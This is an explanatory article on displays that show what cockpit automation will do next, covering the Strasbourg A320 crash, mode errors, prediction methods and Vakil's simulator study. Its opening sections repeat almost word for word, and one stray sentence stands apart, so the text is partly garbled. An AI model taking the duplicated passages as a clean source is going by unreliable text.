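# Displays that show what automation will do next

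## What does a display of intentions show that a status display does not?

Automatic equipment, such as an autopilot, a robot arm or a valve controller in a chemical plant, often runs for minutes or hours while a person supervises it. The person mostly relies on a status display, which shows only the present state of the system or of what it controls, such as speed, altitude, position or temperature. An intention display shows what the automated system is going to do, and when. It might draw the path an aircraft is about to fly, or mark where a robot's hand will be in two seconds. ("Intention" does not imply that the machine has a mind. Its settings and control rules determine much of what it does next, and a display can show this.) Much of the argument for intention displays comes from airliner cockpits, and from accidents in which the automation probably did exactly what its settings required.

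### The Strasbourg descent

On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 was approaching Strasbourg on autopilot in darkness and cloud. The crew had calculated a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute and hit a mountain 10.5 nautical miles short of the runway, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard.

A320 pilots set a descent using one knob and one small window on a panel below the windscreen. The number in the window was either an angle in degrees or a vertical speed in hundreds of feet per minute, and a separate push-button switched between the two. According to *Airbus A320-111*, an accident summary by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, an angle of 3.3 degrees down appeared as "-3.3" and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33". In its *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the Commission of Investigation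 considered it "quite probable" that the pilots believed they were commanding an angle. It considered it equally probable that they knew they were in vertical speed mode and dialled the briefed digits by rote. It considered a fault in the panel very improbable.

The two commands differ by a factor of nearly four. A nautical mile is 6,076 feet and the tangent of 3.3 degrees is 0.0577, so an aircraft on the intended slope loses about 350 feet for each nautical mile it covers. At 145 knots over the ground, an ordinary approach speed, it covers 2.417 miles a minute, and 3,300 divided by 2.417 is about 1,365 feet per mile, a slope of nearly 13 degrees. (The A320 was flying faster than that, and the investigators put its path at impact at about 11 degrees.)

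A side view would show both descents as altitude against distance ahead, starting at 5,000 feet, where the real one began. The intended descent reaches 2,620 feet, the height of the crash site, after 6.8 miles, well past the mountain. The actual descent reaches that height after 1.7 miles, or 43 seconds. With the terrain drawn in, a pilot could have seen that the line ran into a hillside without needing to know which setting was active.

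The timing matters more than the steepness, I think the record suggests, though only the investigators' second-by-second reconstruction makes it visible.

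## What does a display of intentions show that a status display does not?

Automatic equipment, such as an autopilot, a robot arm or the valve controller in a chemical plant, often works for minutes or hours while a person watches over it. The person relies mostly on a status display, which shows only the present state of the system or of what it controls, such as speed, altitude, position or temperature. An intention display shows what the system will do and when. It might draw the path an aircraft is about to fly, or mark where a robot's hand will be in two seconds. The word "intention" does not imply that the machine has a mind. A machine's settings and control rules determine a good deal of what it does next, and a display can show this. Much of the argument for such displays comes from airliner cockpits, and from accidents in which the automation probably did exactly what its settings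 required.

### The Strasbourg descent

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter was approaching Strasbourg on autopilot in darkness and cloud. The captain had briefed a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute and hit a mountain 10.5 nautical miles short of the runway, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard.

A320 pilots set a descent on a panel below the windscreen, using one knob and one small window for two different quantities. The number was either an angle in degrees or a vertical speed in hundreds of feet per minute, and a separate push-button switched between them. According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, an accident summary by the US aviation regulator, the window showed an angle of 3.3 degrees down as "-3.3" and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33". The Commission of Investigation's *Official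 Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) rates it "quite probable" that the pilots believed they were commanding an angle. It gives the same rating to the possibility that they meant to stay in vertical speed and dialled the briefed digits by rote. It considers an equipment fault very improbable.

The two commands differ by a factor of nearly four. A nautical mile is 6,076 feet and the tangent of 3.3 degrees is 0.0577, so an aircraft on the intended slope loses about 350 feet for each nautical mile it covers. At 145 knots over the ground, an ordinary approach speed, it covers 2.417 miles a minute, and 3,300 divided by 2.417 is about 1,365 feet per mile, a slope of nearly 13 degrees. (The A320 was flying faster than that, and the investigators put its path at impact at about 11 degrees.)

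A side view can show both descents as altitude against distance ahead, starting at 5,000 feet, where the real one began. The intended path takes 6.8 miles to come down to 2,620 feet, the height of the crash site, and by then it is well past the mountain. The actual path reaches that height in 1.7 miles, or 43 seconds. With the terrain drawn in, a pilot looking at this view would have seen the path run into a hillside without needing to know which setting was active.

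The timing strengthens the case for displaying intentions. The descent began at 18:19:39. According to the Commission of Investigation's reconstruction, the aircraft dropped below the intended slope at 18:20:05 and struck the ground 32 seconds later. So for the first 26 seconds of a 58-second descent, its altitude was acceptable for its distance from the airport, although its rate of descent was soon far too high. A forecast computed from the number in the window could have shown the mountain almost as soon as the descent began.

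The status instruments did give warnings. The vertical speed needle stopped at 2,000 feet per minute, and beyond that the crew had to read two amber digits, which stayed amber for about 40 seconds. The altimeter was unwinding, but on this kind of approach an altitude means little until the pilot compares it with the distance from a radio beacon, and nothing on the cockpit recording indicates that either pilot did so. The captain noticed the speed building up and extended the air brakes, but he did not address the cause. The flight director bars, crossed lines that show how far the aircraft is from its commanded path, were the biggest problem. Pilots read centred bars as a sign that all is well, but these were centred because the aircraft was following a command that was wrong.

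The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations relating to the ergonomics of the aircraft-crew interface* (1993) call for showing the selected vertical target on the main flight display, in units that could not be confused. They also call for a study of ways to draw the vertical profile, with terrain and safe altitudes, because the navigation screen showed the horizontal situation in detail but not the vertical one. Airbus later improved the status display by changing the panel so that the fatal setting would read "-3300". Drawing the profile is a different kind of remedy, and this type of side view, called a vertical situation display, later became one of the better-studied cockpit aids.

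This crew might not have looked at a side-view display. Both pilots had almost stopped checking the vertical path and were busy correcting a badly judged turn onto the approach course. The captain had also switched his navigation screen from its map to an older compass-style presentation, which might not have included a side view.

### Twelve pilots and the same mistake

Two other crews had already confused the same two settings, at Gatwick in 1988 and San Diego in 1990, but recovered. Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, reproduced the confusion in a simulator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Twelve airline pilots, who averaged 9,800 flight hours, flew landing approaches in cloud. The experimenters told them that the study was about head-up displays, which project flight data onto glass in front of the windscreen, and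 that they would fly five approaches. On the fourth, an experimenter acting as co-pilot selected 3,200 feet per minute instead of 3.2 degrees.

One pilot noticed at once and asked for the right setting. Another took manual control after losing about 1,500 feet. Six more did not take over until they were about 500 feet above the ground, after losing about 2,800 feet, and four flew into the ground. The paper's summary puts seven pilots in the 500-foot group, which would make thirteen in all instead of twelve. Only the first pilot identified the wrong setting before the run ended.

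All twelve pilots remarked on the high descent rate as it happened, and it worried them all. Some asked for air brakes, as the Strasbourg captain had, or for a slightly shallower angle, still believing that they were commanding an angle. Many held back because they assumed the expected path required this descent rate. Their displays included a symbol for the aircraft's direction of flight at that instant, which pointed about eight degrees down. The symbol didn't show the terrain below that path or the distance along it, so the pilots had to work out for themselves where it led.

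No group in the experiment saw a drawn future path, so the results show how badly good status instruments can serve pilots in this situation, but not how much a forecast would have added. The pilots were also new to the head-up display and the angle setting, and Johnson and Pritchett expected a real crew of two to catch the error sooner.

### Modes that change by themselves

Angle and vertical speed are two modes of the autopilot, settings that determine which target it pursues and by what rule. Psychologists already called slips like the one at Strasbourg mode errors, in which someone does the right thing for one mode while the device is in another. They had studied these errors mostly in simple devices such as word processors, which do nothing until somebody types. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argued that the idea no longer covered the problem,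 because cockpit automation could now change modes without a command.

They studied the flight management system, a computer that holds the route and the climb and descent profile the pilots enter, and can steer the aircraft along them. It switches modes when the aircraft reaches a target, and also to keep the aircraft within safe limits. If a pilot commands too steep a climb and the airspeed drifts out of its permitted range, the system abandons the commanded climb rate and switches to a mode that protects the speed. The rate of climb may then change sharply without further input from the pilots.

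A command can also cause a change that nobody requested. According to Sarter and Woods' reconstruction of the 1990 crash of another A320 at Bangalore, the pilot dialled in a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. Because of that timing, the action also engaged a descent mode that put the engines to idle and ignored the programmed altitude limits. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact.

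Events like these are called automation surprises, in which the automation does something its operator did not expect or fails to do what the operator expected. They do not always end in accidents, and pilots encounter them in ordinary service. Earl Wiener, a human factors researcher, had found that about 55 per cent of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that the automation still surprised them. To learn what the surprises were, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes that the pilot had not commanded. Another 25 came from pilots who could not picture the vertical path the computer had worked out, so they could not always anticipate or understand what it did next. Because only about 15 per cent of the pilots replied, the counts are better evidence of the variety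 of surprises than of how often they occur.

A simulator study went further by testing what pilots knew. Twenty pilots, fourteen of whom had about 1,000 hours each in highly automated cockpits, flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco while the researchers questioned them at quiet moments. When asked how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots, sixteen described pulling the throttles back without first disconnecting the autothrottle, which would push the throttles forward again at that speed. One of the four who answered correctly was following procedure and did not know the reason for disconnecting the autothrottle. Five pilots could name both main mode indications to expect during the take-off roll, and only one could give the whole sequence. Five knew the altitude at which the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available.

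These gaps matter because pilots can't watch every indicator at once, so they look at a mode label when they expect it to change. Sarter and Woods point out that a pilot must therefore already know roughly what is coming to catch it on a display of the present. In *What's it doing now?*, a Boeing presentation on automation confusion, Mumaw (2000) likewise counted anticipating the future state as part of monitoring, and tied good monitoring to knowledge of how the system behaves. A pilot with a gap in that knowledge looks at the wrong moment and misses an accurate label. More training can fill some gaps, while an intention display is meant to reduce the need for prediction.

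Wiener summed up cockpit conversation in three questions: "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" Status displays were built to answer the first. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, made answering the third a basic requirement for any automated agent that works with people. In their terms, the agent needs observability, so that users can see what it is doing and will do next relative to the state of the process, and directability, so that users can redirect it fluently when they see cause to step in.

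They argue that displays should have three properties. A display should be oriented to the future, so that operators know what to expect and where to look. It should be oriented to events, marking changes so that people don't have to notice for themselves that one label has replaced another. It should also be oriented to patterns, so that operators can spot something abnormal at a glance without reading and combining separate numbers. The Strasbourg cockpit did poorly on all three. It offered no vertical forecast. It marked a mode change with a box around a few letters for ten seconds, and a pilot could read those letters only by looking almost straight at them. It showed altitude and distance as separate figures that the crew had to compare.

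This argument rests on cases and principles, and no trial has compared one display against another to test it. It also faces the difficulty that what the automation will do depends partly on events that have not happened yet. Sarter and Woods had noted this earlier, when they suggested displays that trace past and predicted behaviour. The demand has since widened. Johnson and Vera (2019) argued in *No AI Is an Island* that the more intelligent a system is, the more it needs skills for working with people.

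### State, plan and forecast

"What it will do next" can mean two things that need separate names, as one of the questionnaire reports shows. Air traffic control had a crew level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the pilots did not change the cruise altitude stored in the computer. The cockpit displayed the point where the descent would begin, and the autopilot, autothrottle and automatic vertical navigation mode were all engaged. The aircraft stayed level past that point while its speed fell from 280 knots to 190. When the pilots finally started the descent, the computer used a descent rate of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the profile. Nine pilots reported descents that failed to start where they should have.

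The crew could see the present state (the altitude, the speed and the engaged modes). They could also see the marked descent point, which was part of the plan, the course of action stored in the automation, which the automation may be unable to carry out. They lacked a forecast, a computed estimate of what will happen given the present settings and conditions. A forecast that used the unchanged altitude entry would have shown a level line through the descent point minutes before the aircraft got there.

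At Strasbourg, a picture of the plan alone might even have done harm, because it would have shown the 3.3-degree slope to the runway that both pilots thought they were flying. A display of both the plan and the forecast would have shown two lines diverging. Both kinds of picture count as intention displays, but a plan can be read directly from the computer's memory, whereas a forecast has to be calculated, and the calculation can be wrong.

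The predictor display, an older type related to the intention display, shows people the results of their own control inputs. On a large ship or a submarine, which responds slowly to the controls, a curve on the screen shows where the vessel will go if the controls stay as they are. The operator, who already knows the goal, adjusts the controls until the curve looks right. With an automated system, the operator may also not know the goal or when it will change. An intention display therefore has to show the controller's active mode, its target, and the conditions under which it will switch, as well as what the vehicle will do. The two types overlap. The Strasbourg crew entered a number on a dial, and a forecast would have shown them what the autopilot was about to do with it.

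### Measuring whether it helps

Researchers compare displays mainly on lead time, detection rate and correct answers about the future. Lead time is how long before a problem occurs the operator notices it, and it is negative if the operator notices afterwards. It depends on which moment the researcher counts as the start of the problem. In Johnson and Pritchett's simulator, the pilots who took control at 500 feet above the ground, while descending at 3,200 feet per minute, were about nine seconds from impact. Their lead time is positive if measured to impact, but negative if measured to the moment the aircraft left its intended path.

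Detection rate is the share of operators who notice a problem in time, or the share of staged problems that someone notices in time. It also depends on what counts as detection. Eight of the twelve pilots acted before hitting the ground, two acted with a safe amount of height left, and one recognised that the mode was wrong.

The most direct test of an intention display is to ask people what will happen next and count the right answers, as Sarter and Woods did with mode indications. Asking pilots how well they understand the system is a poor substitute, because they may be unaware of gaps in their knowledge. Some of those twenty pilots were startled by their own mistakes, and one remarked, "I never knew that I did not know this." One common way to ask direct questions is to freeze the simulation, blank the screens and question the pilot about the situation. Sarter and Woods objected that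 the pilot can infer from the question what is relevant, so a correct answer does not prove that the pilot would have thought of it unprompted. They preferred to build events into the flight that an alert pilot would visibly react to, and to ask about the reasons afterwards. That method can miss a pilot's understanding, since a pilot may know what is coming and still do nothing about it.

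## How does a machine work out what it will do next, and how is it drawn?

An intention display must work out, minutes in advance, what the autopilot will do next. A computer can extend the present trend, read the plan already stored in the automation, or run a model of the vehicle and its control rules faster than real time. These three methods can give very different predictions, even for an aircraft in a routine descent.

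### Extending the trend

Extrapolation is a forecast that assumes the present rate of change continues. If the computer measures an altitude h and its rate of change r, the forecast for t seconds ahead is h + rt.

Cockpits have had such instruments for decades. On a vertical situation display, a short line ahead of the aircraft symbol shows the current direction of flight. On the map, an arc marks where the aircraft will reach the altitude the pilot has selected. Vakil (1996) reports in *Development and Evaluation of a Prototype Electronic Vertical Situation Display* that the arc moves as conditions change and that pilots have adapted to this.

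A more elaborate version adds the acceleration a, which gives h + rt + ½at², and further terms can follow. *Developments in Predictive Displays for Discrete and Continuous Tasks* (Goillau, 1978) describes a classification by Bernotat and Widlok in which a power series like this is the simplest kind of predictor. Bernotat's group in West Germany used the series to help pilots steady and guide an aircraft over short periods, often drawing just one predicted point. The series doesn't account for how a particular vehicle responds, so its errors grow the further ahead it predicts.

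Extrapolating from an automated vehicle's present motion can miss changes the automation is about to make, however many terms the calculation uses. For example, an autopilot that is slowing an aircraft to 250 knots will stop slowing it at that speed. The autopilot's control rule determines this, and even precise measurements of the present motion can't reveal it.

None of this matters much over very short periods. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman, 2025) tested a remote-driving display that uses constant-velocity extrapolation over 150 milliseconds. That is enough because the display only has to offset signal delay and show where the car already is.

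### Reading out the plan

The flight management system stores its route as a list of waypoints, some with constraints, which are altitudes or speeds the aircraft must meet there. It uses this list to calculate a descent profile in advance. Etherington, Kramer and colleagues, in *Increasing Pilot's Understanding of Future Automation State*, describe two ways to build one. A performance path is a glide with the engines at idle from the start of the descent to the first constrained waypoint. A geometric path is a straight line between two constrained waypoints, or a descent at a fixed angle, and is usually shallower.

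To show the plan, a display only has to fetch this profile and draw it. For a long time, cockpit displays drew only the horizontal route. The vertical plan was shown as pages of text, so pilots had to flip through the altitude and speed restrictions and picture the path in their heads. A side view became available on the Boeing 737 in 2003, and later on other aircraft types.

The plan records exactly what the computer worked out earlier, so it goes out of date. Etherington and colleagues point out that air traffic control rarely lets a crew complete a plan as the computer first built it. The autopilot may also be in a mode that ignores the plan. In Vakil's simulator, an altitude that the pilot dials on the autopilot panel overrides the stored profile. In one of his examples, an aircraft starts a programmed descent from 12,000 feet but levels off at 10,000 because somebody has dialled in that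 altitude, and it doesn't fly any part of the profile below that.

### Running a model ahead of the aircraft

Fast-time simulation adds the automation's control logic to the prediction. The computer starts a model of the vehicle and a copy of that logic from the present moment and runs them much faster than real time. NASA's Ames Research Center developed a trajectory prediction system for airliners that works this way. *Trajectory Prediction and Alerting for Aircraft Mode and Energy State Awareness* (Shish, Kaneshige and colleagues, 2015) says that the system extrapolates the aircraft's state, but it uses the word loosely, because the algorithms apply the control laws of the flight management system, autopilot and autothrottle, together with the logic for changing modes.

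In outline, a program of this kind does the following:

1. Copy the vehicle's present state (position, altitude, speed, configuration) into the model, along with the active mode, its targets and the stored plan.
2. Apply the active mode's control rule to find what it commands, and step the model forward by a short interval, such as one second.
3. Test every condition that would change the mode, such as reaching the selected altitude or leaving the permitted speed range. If one holds, change the mode in the model.
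4. Record the new position and any change of mode.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the simulated time reaches the prediction horizon, which is how far into the future the display looks. Then draw the path and the changes.
6. Go back to step 1 whenever the operator changes a setting, and at regular intervals in any case.

The model of the aircraft can be fairly crude. *Emerging Technologies for Airplane State Awareness and Prediction*, a set of NASA slides by Schuet, describes a simplified model in which bank angle, flight path angle and thrust each follow their commands as a first-order system with a rate limit. "First-order" means that each quantity approaches its commanded value at a speed proportional to the remaining gap. With a time constant of four seconds, for example, the aircraft closes about 63 per cent of the gap in four seconds and 95 per cent in twelve. The rate limit caps the speed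 when the gap is large.

Getting the mode logic right may be harder. When Vakil built his simulator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he found no satisfactory answers in the published literature to several questions about what an autopilot does in awkward situations, so he wrote three rules himself. One set the mode the automation returns to by default. Another ranked the competing targets. The third kept the automation in a protective mode, such as the one that takes over when the aircraft gets too slow, until the aircraft reached the selected altitude or, in some cases, a level stretch of the stored profile. If a programmer copies a rule like that wrongly, the display will show a clean line to the wrong altitude even if the physics is correct.

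NASA's system also assumes that the flaps, the landing gear and every selection on the autopilot panel will stay as they are for the whole forecast, so the line shows where the aircraft will go if the crew changes nothing. If a pilot lowers the flaps or extends the air brakes, the system updates the prediction immediately. Near an airport the crew always changes something, and a line that leaves out the flaps they are about to lower is wrong in a predictable direction. Programmers could include the crew's likely actions, but then a pilot couldn't tell from the line whether the automation was going to level the aircraft off or the program had assumed that the pilot would.

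### One descent, three forecasts

NASA's researchers demonstrated the system with an ordinary request from air traffic control. An aircraft bound for Kennedy airport in New York is cruising at 19,000 feet and must cross a waypoint called CAMRN at 11,000 feet and 250 knots. The stored plan is a glide at about 290 knots with the engines at idle, then a shallower stretch just before the waypoint to slow down. Etherington and colleagues compare the shape of this descent to a hockey stick. Just before the descent begins, the controller asks the crew to slow to 250 knots early.

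A jet with its engines at idle can't easily slow down and descend at the same time. Drag removes energy at a limited rate, so the faster the aircraft loses speed, the more slowly it can lose height. The shallow stretch therefore now comes before the steep one, which turns the hockey-stick shape upside down.

The numbers below are invented, except for the 8,000 feet the aircraft has to lose. The aircraft is 27 nautical miles from the waypoint. It loses 150 feet per mile for 5 miles while it slows, then 330 feet per mile for the remaining 22. The plan has the same two pieces in the opposite order. The table gives the altitude lost, in feet, according to each method.

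| Miles flown | Stored plan | Extrapolation from the start | Fast-time simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,650 | 750 | 750 |
| 22 | 7,260 | 3,300 | 6,360 |
| 25 | 7,710 | 3,750 | 7,350 |
| 27 | 8,010 | 4,050 | 8,010 |

Extrapolation puts the aircraft 3,950 feet too high at the waypoint, while the simulation puts it within 10 feet of the target altitude. The plan also ends on target, but after five miles the aircraft is 900 feet above the planned path, and it stays that far above for the next 17 miles. The two paths meet only at the waypoint, because the plan flattens over the last five miles while the aircraft keeps descending steeply.

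A pilot who can see only the plan and the trend has reason to worry, because the aircraft is well above its path and the trend line misses the waypoint by nearly 4,000 feet. According to Etherington and colleagues, pilots in this position almost always extend the air brakes to force the aircraft back onto the plan, which wastes fuel and shakes the passengers. Here they would be correcting an error that was about to disappear. The extrapolation becomes accurate as soon as the aircraft stops slowing, since 330 feet per mile is then the true trend. But at 300 knots over the ground, the aircraft takes a minute to fly the five miles where the extrapolation is wrong, and the crew probably decides whether to brake during that minute.

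A real descent would not match its plan this closely. The idle gradient changes with speed, weight and wind, so the aircraft might arrive a few hundred feet high or low. The simulation can include those effects as far as the computer has accurate data on the conditions.

### From analogue computers to the autopilot

The idea of running a model faster than the thing it represents dates back to Ziebolz and Paynter in 1953, according to *A Fundamental Study of Predictive Display Systems* (Warner, 1969), a University of Michigan report for NASA. In their method, an analogue computer repeatedly solves the vehicle's equations on a compressed time scale. Sensors reset it to the vehicle's present state at the start of each run.

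Warner credits the same pair with the idea of a predictive display, but Goillau says their theory, which he dates to 1954, was for fully automatic control that a person could not override. In his account, Kelley turned it into a display in 1958 by replacing the automatic controller with a human operator. Goillau gives figures for one machine of Kelley's design. It resets 50 times a second, so each cycle lasts 20 milliseconds. The reset takes 1 millisecond, and in the remaining 19 the machine runs at 500 times real speed, which lets it predict the next 9.5 seconds.

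Engineers already had another aid for steering sluggish vehicles, the quickened, or command, display. It combines position, speed and acceleration into one error signal, which the operator uses the controls to keep at zero. This can make steering much easier, but Goillau objects that the display gives operators commands without showing them the vehicle's path or state, so they depend entirely on the error signal. The flight director bars at Strasbourg had much the same weakness.

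Warner sorted predictive displays, which help someone who is steering, by what they assume about future control. On-line prediction assumes that the operator's present input stays as it is. Off-line prediction assumes some change, such as the operator letting the stick return to its centre after a short delay. With exploratory prediction, the operator tries out an input on a model of the vehicle and applies it to the real one only if the result looks good.

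Supervisory prediction is for someone watching an automatic controller run the vehicle, so the predictor must model the controller as well as the vehicle. This is essentially the forecast behind an intention display, but Warner gave it only a short definition and a diagram. In his experiment, people steered a simple simulated mass with on-line prediction, exploratory prediction or no prediction, so he did not test supervisory prediction. NASA's system combines supervisory and on-line prediction, since it simulates the autopilot and holds the pilot's settings constant.

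Some of Warner's concerns came from the slow computers of his day. If each run took a long time, the picture lagged behind the vehicle and flickered, so a designer had to trade the detail of the model against the length of the forecast and the number of runs per second. Designers still face other problems he raised, including what to draw and how far ahead to look.

### What goes on the screen

NASA's side view shows all three kinds of forecast together. A magenta line is the plan, a short white line ahead of the aircraft symbol is the extrapolation, and a green line is the simulation, which shows the path the aircraft will fly with its present settings. In the CAMRN descent, the white line points well above the waypoint, but the green line curves down to meet the magenta one there, so a pilot can see that the extrapolation is a false alarm.

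Where the mode changes in the simulation, the system draws a green circle on the green line and labels it with the new mode. For instance, ALT CAP means the autopilot starts to level off at the selected altitude, and G/S means it picks up the radio beam that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Pilots can see from the circles when to check the mode panel, even if they have forgotten the rule behind the change.

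The horizontal map shows the same line and circles. Crews who tried the system, mostly in descents, found them less useful there and wanted to remove the text from the map but keep the line.

Vakil's prototype had most of these parts in 1996. It sat below the map and showed the stored profile as a magenta line, the predicted path as a green line, and the mode changes as circles. A window along the top named the current mode and, to its right, the coming modes, each above the point where it would take over. The names slid left as the aircraft approached those points. Under each name, the window showed which control, elevator or throttle, would hold the speed and which would hold the path. Vakil wanted the display to answer Wiener's three questions, and showing the role of each control was meant to answer "Why did it do that?"

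He also used colour to distinguish two kinds of mode change. Green circles marked changes that somebody had programmed, such as levelling off at a selected altitude, and yellow circles marked uncommanded changes that the automation would make to keep the aircraft within its speed limits. In his main example, a pilot has commanded too steep a climb towards 39,000 feet. Five miles ahead, the green line bends at a yellow circle, where a low-speed mode sets maximum climb thrust and uses the elevators to hold the minimum speed. About 40 miles ahead, the aircraft levels off at a green circle. Etherington and colleagues describe only green circles in NASA's system, which seems a loss because uncommanded changes are a known cause of surprises.

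The two systems differ more in how they compute the green line. Vakil's program extrapolated the path rather than simulating the aircraft. It extended the present direction of flight in a straight line until the line met a target (the selected altitude, a waypoint, the stored profile, the radio beam) or until the aircraft's acceleration would take it past a speed limit. It then switched to the next mode, used that mode's known behaviour to set a new slope, and drew another straight piece. This method takes very little computing and gets many descents roughly right.

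The logic Vakil describes would probably have failed on the CAMRN descent. The aircraft reaches its new speed without changing mode or meeting a target, so nothing in the logic would end the first straight piece after five miles. The line would have continued at 150 feet per mile, as it does with plain extrapolation. Vakil acknowledged that winds, temperature, weight and pilots' inputs limit this kind of anticipation, and noted that a straight-line estimate improves as the aircraft gets closer to the change.

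Both designs still label the coming modes with abbreviations, so a pilot has to know, for example, that in VNAV SPD the flight management system gives up the stored path to protect the speed. Mumaw (2021), in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*, proposes an "interpreter" display that shows in simple graphics what the autopilot and its companion systems are doing and will do next. He designed it as an extra screen that airlines could add to existing cockpits without changing the old panel. He thinks researchers' better interfaces did not reach new airliners for economic reasons. A changed cockpit can require more training, make certification riskier, and lose the manufacturer the common type rating, which lets pilots fly several versions of an aircraft on one qualification.

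Such graphics can be simple. An earlier redesign replaced the letters on the mode panel with pictures, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes one of them. A small aircraft with its nose tilted down means that a descent mode is active. Beside it are the speed the autopilot is holding, 250 knots, and the altitude at which it will level off, 5,000 feet. A continuous line means that no change of mode is coming. The computer only has to read out the mode and its targets to draw this picture, so it needs no simulation. The picture shows the present and next states at a glance, but it doesn't show when or where the aircraft changes from one to the other, so it could not have shown whether the aircraft would make CAMRN.

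### How far ahead to look

The horizon must be at least as long as the time people need to act. Suppose the aircraft in the example really was going to cross the waypoint 900 feet too high, and air brakes would steepen its descent by 150 feet per mile (both figures are again invented). The crew would need to use the air brakes for six miles, which takes 72 seconds at 300 knots, and would need some time before that to notice and decide. With a one-minute horizon, they would find out too late to remove the whole error.

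A horizon that short would also make the simulation pointless. In the first minute the aircraft covers exactly the five miles over which it slows down, so the simulated and extrapolated lines would be identical.

Warner generally advised making the horizon roughly proportional to the system's response time, and long enough to include the event on which the decision depends. A longer line adds clutter. Goillau puts the horizons of steering aids at seconds and those of factory scheduling aids at hours. When Kelley let people adjust the horizon in a submarine task, they shortened it as the vessel went faster, and he suggested measuring it in distance instead of time. For an aircraft, a five-minute horizon covers 25 nautical miles at 300 knots and half that at 150.

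The growth of error sets an upper limit. Etherington and colleagues give this as the reason for stopping NASA's line at five minutes. Different errors grow in different ways:

- A steady mistake of 10 knots in the wind puts the aircraft 0.17 miles out after one minute and 0.83 miles out after five. At 330 feet per mile, the latter is about 275 feet of altitude.
- An acceleration that the forecast leaves out causes an error of ½at², so the error after five minutes is 25 times the error after one.
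- A mode change that the forecast misses causes no error at all until it happens. After that, the error depends on how differently the two modes behave.

A rough prediction can still be useful. Warner cites a study by Bernotat in which even inaccurate predictions helped people control an unstable system, and one by Kelley in which the useful prediction horizon shrank as the model became less accurate. He adds that distant predictions often don't need to be as accurate as near ones, because a coarse correction is enough while the target is far away. But the people in those studies were steering, so they could correct a small misjudgement a moment later. A supervisor may look at the predicted line once and decide to leave the automation alone, so the same error could matter more.

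The two limits can conflict, because the next constraint may lie beyond the point where the line has to stop. In the example, the waypoint is 27 miles away, and at 300 knots a five-minute line ends after 25. At the end of the line, the aircraft is predicted to be still 360 feet above the plan. To reach the target, it has to lose 650 feet in the last two miles, or 325 per mile. It will be losing 330 per mile, so it will reach the target, but the pilot has to work this out, and the display was meant to make such calculations unnecessary. A drawn path helps more than a single predicted point would because, as Warner noted, people can continue a curve by eye. After another 24 seconds, the line reaches the waypoint and shows whether the aircraft will meet the target. With a waypoint 40 miles away, the wait would be three minutes, and by then many crews would have used the air brakes.

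Etherington and colleagues suggest extending the line to the next constrained waypoint when conditions are changing significantly. This could help pilots, because *Simulation Study of Technology for Predicted Flight Deck Alerting of Energy* (2020) points out that they get little training in judging whether the automation will meet the constraints ahead. Warner had considered the same remedy for landings, with the line covering all the time left to run, but warned that such a long forecast might be too inaccurate to show. To reach the waypoint 40 miles away, the line would have to cover eight minutes, and the error caused by a 10-knot mistake in the wind would grow from 275 feet to 440. A crew that only wants to know whether the air brakes can stay retracted would probably accept that error, but the line would also assume that nobody changes a setting for eight minutes, which is harder to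 accept on the way into New York.

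## Do pilots notice trouble sooner when they see the predicted path?

Pilots sometimes notice trouble sooner when they see the predicted path, by as much as a minute. The clearest evidence comes from 1996, when Vakil timed how quickly eight airline pilots noticed trouble with and without his prototype side-view display. The display drew the predicted path as a green line and marked upcoming mode changes with circles. Later researchers had better simulators and ran far more flights, but they mostly asked pilots for ratings and opinions.

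### Eight pilots, seven problems

Vakil's volunteers all had experience of highly automated airliners and averaged about 8,600 flight hours, a quarter of them in such cockpits. Each pilot sat in the captain's seat and monitored the flight, while an experimenter acted as first officer, worked the autopilot and followed recorded instructions from air traffic control. When anything worried the pilots, they pressed a button and said what was wrong, and the computer logged the time. Vakil thought watching screens was too light a job compared with real flying, so he also had the pilots use the control stick to keep a drifting bar centred.

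Every pilot faced each problem twice, once with the side view and once without. The second time, Vakil moved the problem to different airspace, with new altitudes and waypoints, so that the pilot would not recognise it. Half the pilots began with the side view. A third of the runs contained no problem.

He took the problems from published accounts and from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a NASA collection of pilots' own incident reports. *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding* (Feary, McCrobie and colleagues, 1998) summarises an analysis by Vakil's group of 184 such reports, all describing automation surprises. Mistakes in typing the flight plan into the computer played a part in 46 per cent of them, and failure to notice or anticipate a mode change played a part in 20 per cent. Some reports involved both.

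The table gives the average difference the display made. For two of the problems, Vakil measured how far the aircraft was from the correct altitude when the pilot spoke up, and for the other five he measured time.

| Problem | With the display, pilots reacted | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Speed falls too low in a climb | 60.6 seconds sooner | 95% |
| Speed rises too high in a descent | 40.3 seconds sooner | 95% |
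| Landing beam fails on approach | 17.2 seconds sooner | 80% |
| Tailwind forces a mode change | 4.7 seconds sooner | Not significant |
| Aircraft suddenly climbs on approach | 0.8 seconds later | Low |
| Autopilot does not level off | After 45.8 feet less deviation | Not significant |
| First officer dials the wrong altitude | After 117.1 feet more deviation | Not significant |

The two large gains came when air traffic control asked for more than the aircraft could do. In the climb, the controller gave the crew an altitude to reach by a certain waypoint, then told them to hold a set rate of climb up to 35,000 feet. The aircraft could not climb that fast without slowing down, and its speed fell until a protective mode stopped holding the set rate. In the descent, an urgent clearance to 17,000 feet led the first officer to dial in a very steep rate. The aircraft reached its maximum speed,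 a protective mode made the descent shallower, and the aircraft crossed the next waypoint too high.

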